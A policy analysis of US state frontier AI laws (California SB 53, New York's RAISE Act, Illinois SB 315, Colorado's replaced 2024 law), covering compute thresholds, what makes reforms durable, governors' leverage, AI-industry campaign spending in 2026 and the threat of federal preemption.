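In California, only the Legislature, or voters through a ballot measure, can change the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It sends its report to the Legislature, which does not have to respond.

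SB 53 tells the department what to consider. Besides federal and international thresholds and the views of companies, academics and others, these are:

- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- whether the test is simple
- whether outsiders can check the result

Compute and revenue thresholds meet these criteria better than capability tests do. The department could still recommend a lower threshold or a second test, but it would have to weigh the loss of certainty.

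SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack because of its definition of a critical safety incident, which the review does not have to address. Even a perfect new compute threshold would not have brought the hack under the law. The department must "assess recent evidence and developments" relevant to the whole act, so its report could discuss the hack, but it only has to recommend changes to the three definitions of who and what the law covers.

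SB 1047 would have relied less on legislators to keep its definition of a covered model current. Under amendments that a California State Assembly committee proposed in 2024, a new state body could have updated that definition starting in 2027. The European Commission has a similar power over the EU threshold. An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can, and without reopening the rest of the law. If California legislators introduce a bill to lower the compute threshold, companies can ask for other changes in the same bill, such as smaller penalties or a later deadline for incident reports.

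If an agency can change the threshold, a governor who opposes the law could appoint officials who raise it until the law covers almost nobody, without the legislature ever voting to weaken it. Fixing the number in the statute protects against that. New York's oversight office, for example, can write rules, but those rules cannot override a number in the statute.

California, New York and Illinois now use the same compute threshold, which makes it harder to change. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, the change would affect models sold nationwide, and developers would have to work out which of their models each state covered. That would strengthen the argument for federal preemption. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27, little would change in practice, because large developers would still need a framework under New York and Illinois law for models between the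 old and new thresholds.

### Amendment, or a law that covers the wrong models?

Companies complain about a threshold that is too low because it requires them to act. Very few people complain about one that is too high, since the developers it misses have no reason to object and the public doesn't notice that they aren't filing reports. A frontier law with an outdated threshold is therefore more likely to stay in force and miss dangerous models than to be amended quickly.

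The revenue test makes this outcome even more likely. Unlike the businesses that Colorado's 2024 law would have covered, small companies that cross the 10^26 compute threshold will have little reason to campaign for changes to SB 53, because the law will require little of them. The revenue test therefore protects the law from repeal, but it also removes some of the pressure to update it.

Suppose that in 2029 a company with $40 million in revenue distills a model using 8 × 10^25 operations, and the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company would not be a frontier developer under any of the three state frontier laws, even if those laws were still in force with every duty intact and passed all three tests of durability. It would not have to publish a framework or report an incident, and its employees would not get the special whistleblower protections in California's law.

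The findings in California's SB 53 acknowledge that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The act leaves the timing to future legislators. The lack of any amendment since the Hugging Face hack suggests that they may be slow to act.

An outdated threshold would still cover the biggest developers, at least for a while. A company whose largest model used 10^27 operations could cut its training compute by 80% and still exceed the 10^26 threshold. But it could distill a capable model using fewer than 10^26 operations and leave that model out of the framework. Legislators could close this gap without lowering the threshold for anyone else by requiring large frontier developers to include any general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities come close to those of their best model.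 These companies would have to run more tests, but most already have the staff and methods.

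## Which political forces weaken, preserve or strengthen state AI laws?

State AI laws have fared worst when they applied to many businesses and the governor wanted them changed. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions met both conditions, and legislators replaced it before it took effect. The frontier laws apply to a handful of companies, some of which now support them. Political committees funded by the AI industry spent heavily in the 2026 elections and did much better in California's legislative races than in the contested races for Congress.

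### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows federal reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other subjects after Congress passed them. According to a review by Kelman (2008), Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public and had few powerful interest groups behind them. Each citizen gains little from such a reform and soon stops paying attention, while the companies that lost something keep lobbying.

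Patashnik argues that a reform is more likely to survive if the people who gain from it organize to defend it, and if the people who must comply make investments they can't easily undo. Airline deregulation met the second condition. In 1978 Congress arranged to abolish the agency that had protected airlines from competition, and airlines then invested on the assumption that the old rules would not return. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the lobbyists and the procedures for passing tax bills in place. Patashnik and Zelizer write in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that Congress has since filled the tax code with loopholes again.

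Delay can also hurt a reform. The original Social Security program began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. By 1939 it was losing popularity to a rival program that paid people immediately, so Congress moved the first payments up to 1940.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cited research on how often federal programs change. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending outright. Over a decade, about 37% of programs would end or change substantially at 4.5% a year, and about 10% would end outright at 1% a year. Those rates come from spending programs, whose recipients have a reason to defend them. The frontier AI laws pay nobody, so they may be easier to change, though legislators looking for budget cuts would save little by repealing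 them.

The frontier laws do poorly on Patashnik's first condition. If a safety framework prevents a catastrophe, nobody will know whose lives it saved. The laws' defenders are mostly advocates, along with a few AI companies. Independent auditors may also come to defend the Illinois law, because it will create yearly work for them. Patashnik and Zelizer note that reforms with widely spread benefits can survive when they bring income to firms that provide a service. But the audits begin in 2028, so auditors will have no income from them to protect in 2027, when legislators could still drop the requirement.

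The laws come somewhat closer to meeting the second condition. Large developers have written frameworks, assigned staff to them and set up ways to report incidents. These are small investments compared with an airline's, and a company could withdraw a framework in a day. Still, a company that has already paid to comply gains little from repeal and may not want its rivals released from the same duties.

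### Colorado, California and Illinois compared

Colorado's law is the clearest case of political backlash. Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or threaten existing arrangements. Colorado's law covered businesses across the economy, and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, the law firm Taft's account of the law's replacement.

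| | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Businesses in many industries | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | Same as California |
| Time from signing to start date | 20 months, later 25 | 3 months | 6 months; 18 for frameworks and audits |
| Governor | Signed with reservations and asked for changes | Signed after vetoing a broader bill | Signed and publicly championed it |
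| AI companies | Industry opposition | OpenAI opposed it | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
| Final votes | 28–7 and 41–22 | Passed by a heavily Democratic legislature | 52–5 and 110–0 |
| Result | Replaced before it took effect | In force without amendment | Stricter than the laws it copied |

Three laws are too few to show which of five explanations is right, especially when most of the differences between the laws would favor the same outcome. Colorado had the most businesses to satisfy, the longest wait before its law took effect and a governor who had doubts about it. It also passed its law earlier than the other states and tried to regulate a different problem. Any of these differences could have made the law easier to undo.

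A governor can weaken a narrow law that has a large majority behind it. New York's RAISE Act covered only a few companies and passed the state Senate almost unanimously, yet Governor Hochul made legislators remove its ban on releasing dangerous models. Illinois legislators passed a similarly narrow law by a similarly large margin, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it with its audit requirement intact. The most obvious difference is the governors' attitudes, but Illinois legislators could also copy two finished laws and had OpenAI's support.

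The size of the majority that passed a law probably matters less to its durability than the table suggests. Patashnik and Zelizer cite Maltzman and Shipan's finding that Congress is more likely to amend a law that many members voted against, and Colorado fits that pattern. But Patashnik and Zelizer describe the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which passed overwhelmingly. Opponents falsely told older Americans that they would all have to pay an extra $800 a year. Congress repealed the law about a year later, again by large margins.

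The effect of a long wait is harder to judge. It gives opponents time to organize, but legislators also allow more time when a law is demanding or when they already expect to revise it. Illinois will provide a useful test in 2027. If legislators there leave the framework and audit duties unchanged for the whole 18 months, a long wait alone probably did not undo Colorado's law.

One leading company's opposition is not enough to undo a law. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but the law took effect on time and unchanged.

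### Governors have the most leverage before they sign

A governor has more leverage before signing a bill, because legislators who want a law must bargain to avoid a veto. After signing, the governor needs a majority in both chambers to change it. Hochul used her leverage before signing and got her rewrite in about three months. Colorado's Jared Polis signed first and asked for changes, and legislators took two years to pass a replacement. Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 had a similar effect to Hochul's threat, leading Scott Wiener to write a milder bill.

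Governor Pritzker defended state regulation before signing SB 315, saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no rules (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). After saying that in public, he would find it awkward to sign a bill weakening the law a year later.

That protection lasts only while the governor is in office. Newsom's second and final term ends in January 2027, and after that his successor will decide whether to sign changes to SB 53. Political donors are also spending on governors' races. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Florida is one of the main battlegrounds over state AI laws.

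### AI companies disagree with one another

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that durable policies tend to weaken and divide their opponents. AI companies are divided over state AI laws. Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 and sent representatives to the signing, while xAI has sued three states over other AI laws. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025 but supported SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and then asked California to strengthen its law.

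Dougherty reports that OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer explained the company's position to an Illinois Senate committee in April. She said the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could develop "aligned frameworks" that set a national direction. This position supports state laws that match one another, but it might not extend to a state that required something very different. It is also compatible with a federal law that copied the states' requirements and then displaced their laws.

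Trade groups have been less accommodating. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told Illinois legislators that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The legislature kept the audits anyway. The objection could come up again in 2027 if there are still no agreed standards when companies have to hire auditors.

A company's leaders can also fund political causes that differ from its public position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant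 backing from Anthropic.

### Campaign money in 2026

Both networks work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The table shows the races most relevant to state AI laws.

| Race | Spending | Result |
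|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores and about $15 million for him, from AI networks | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| San Francisco's seat in Congress | At least $18 million for Scott Wiener and $5 million for Connie Chan, from all sources | Wiener won |
| South Carolina, US Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
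| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First's network | Evans lost |
| California Legislature | At least $50 million, from technology companies and investors | Almost all the candidates backed by the main tech-funded groups won |

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, was Leading the Future's main target, even though the group had accepted the version of the bill that Hochul signed. It had opposed only his original bill, according to Newsday. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on his race. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, probably because it includes other groups.

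Lasher led Bores by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). This is hard to call a victory over AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Axios also relays the view that the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the race by almost two to one, so Bores's defeat shows little about how effective political spending is against a candidate without funding.

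The campaign against Bores could still discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills. But while it was under way, the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against. AI and crypto groups had also spent heavily in the state's March primaries, with mixed results, according to Fortune (2026). A unanimous vote may offer some protection because it leaves donors no obvious legislator to punish, though the sponsors are still easy to identify.

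Scott Wiener's election to Congress shows that writing a frontier AI law need not end a political career. He won even though Nancy Pelosi, who had held the seat for decades, endorsed his opponent, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). But he also had experience, an early start and far more money, according to Zhou and Gilman's *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (2026), so his victory is weak evidence that voters rewarded him for SB 53, the frontier AI law he wrote. He will also leave the legislature that can amend SB 53, but he will have a vote in Congress on federal preemption.

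The general election is a poor test of whether AI money sways results, because only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge. Most of Leading the Future's other general election money went to candidates who were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races with a result, and $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on Ohio's US Senate race.

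**California's legislative races** matter more for SB 53 than any of these, because state legislators can amend it by a simple majority. Tech-backed candidates did very well in those races. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats, many after beating more progressive, union-backed opponents. In one Assembly primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking the labor leader Ada Briceño and promoting her rival. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

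Not all of this money comes from opponents of AI regulation. California Leads, which spent $17 million, gets most of its funds from Meta and Google. Meta has also set up a separate super PAC for state races, whose strategist wanted legislators "who will champion our tech future," according to Quartz (2025). But Larsen was a principal funder of Grow California, the largest group, which spent $24 million. He also funds a committee that works mainly on AI regulation and backed the Democrat who beat Evans in Colorado. White places that Democrat on the AI safety side.

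Nine members are also a small part of the 120-member legislature. They could matter more in a close vote on a new duty, such as a kill switch, than to the survival of SB 53, which no large company is publicly trying to repeal. The most likely effect of technology money in California is to keep the law as mild as it is now.

### Public opinion and incidents

Patashnik puts little weight on polls from the time a law passes. He told the Niskanen Center that many policies are complex, that people need time to see their effects, and that organized interests usually matter more in the long run. He makes a partial exception for prominent subjects such as health care. From the start, the public liked the Affordable Care Act's protection for people with existing illnesses and disliked its penalty for going without insurance, and only the protection survived.

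AI is becoming a prominent subject, but public anger about it is mostly about things other than frontier safety. In November, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Data centers affect people's neighborhoods, and a voter who opposes one may never have heard of a safety framework. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaigns. Public anger still makes it risky for politicians to be seen helping AI companies, which probably protects the frontier laws from open repeal. It protects them much less from technical amendments that few people notice.

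Incidents have given legislators reasons to act. Dougherty reports that Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a water utility. Didech also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly.

The Hugging Face hack prompted calls to strengthen SB 53, but no frontier AI law has changed yet. This is partly because California's legislative session ended on August 31, which left little time to write and pass an amendment. If legislators still have not acted by the end of the 2027 session, it will be fair to conclude that the hack was not enough to make them amend the law.

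Laws passed in response to a crisis can also lose support when people forget the crisis. Patashnik and Zelizer argued that opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, could more easily call its rules unnecessary if markets were booming ten years later. The three frontier laws are less exposed to this argument because legislators passed them to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened. But several years without a catastrophe would make audits and reports look unnecessary, even if they had helped prevent one.

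### How copying protects laws and exposes them

Illinois legislators started from the laws in California and New York. According to Dougherty, they estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market. A large developer would therefore find it hard to leave all three.

Colorado had no such protection. Its law followed a Connecticut bill that never passed, so for two years only Colorado imposed these duties. This made the warning that technology companies would avoid the state more believable. Other states learned from Colorado's trouble what not to copy.

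Copying also makes each new law easier for companies to accept, which helps explain why OpenAI could support a bill in Illinois months after opposing one in California. Legislators can add to a model law once others have tested it politically. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape SB 315, wants the next step to be an outside judgment of whether an AI model is safe to release, which the Illinois audits do not require.

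But using California's law as a model can also weaken stricter legislation in other states, as happened when New York Governor Hochul used it to rewrite the RAISE Act. States also copy each other's mistakes. All three laws share the narrow definition of a critical safety incident that left out the Hugging Face hack, and correcting it everywhere would take three separate bills.

When states copy each other's laws, opponents can also target them all at once, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act showed. Developers could reuse an argument that defeated one law in court against the others. Copying therefore protects the laws well if one state decides to weaken or repeal its own, but it offers hardly any protection against Congress or the Supreme Court.

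### Has the federal threat made states retreat?

Some supporters of state regulation feared that President Trump's December 2025 order would pressure states into dropping their AI laws. So far the White House has had more influence in Republican-led states than in Democratic-led ones. A Republican legislator who ignores a call from White House staff risks a quarrel with the president and his voters, while a Democrat in Illinois who does the same risks much less and may even benefit.

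The largest Democratic states have not retreated, and New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after the order. Pritzker and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, both cited Congress's failure to act as a reason for the state to act. Federal hostility without a federal law seems to have encouraged regulation in these states.

Colorado's leaders had already promised to revise the state's AI law in 2024, before the federal order named it. Legislators replaced the law five months after the order. The federal threat did not give them the idea, but it may have affected when they acted and what they settled for.

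Hochul's motives in New York are harder to determine. She may have wanted a milder bill partly to give the Justice Department less to attack, but her demands also matched what technology companies wanted. A wish to satisfy those companies would have produced much the same law.

Counting new laws also misses part of the order's effect, because it leaves out bills that legislators dropped or never wrote. Quartz reported in 2025 that 38 states had already adopted AI laws that year, so a continuing flow of new laws in 2026 could hide a decline in ambitious bills. The evidence rules out a general retreat, but it doesn't rule out a less visible one in states whose leaders want to stay on good terms with the White House.
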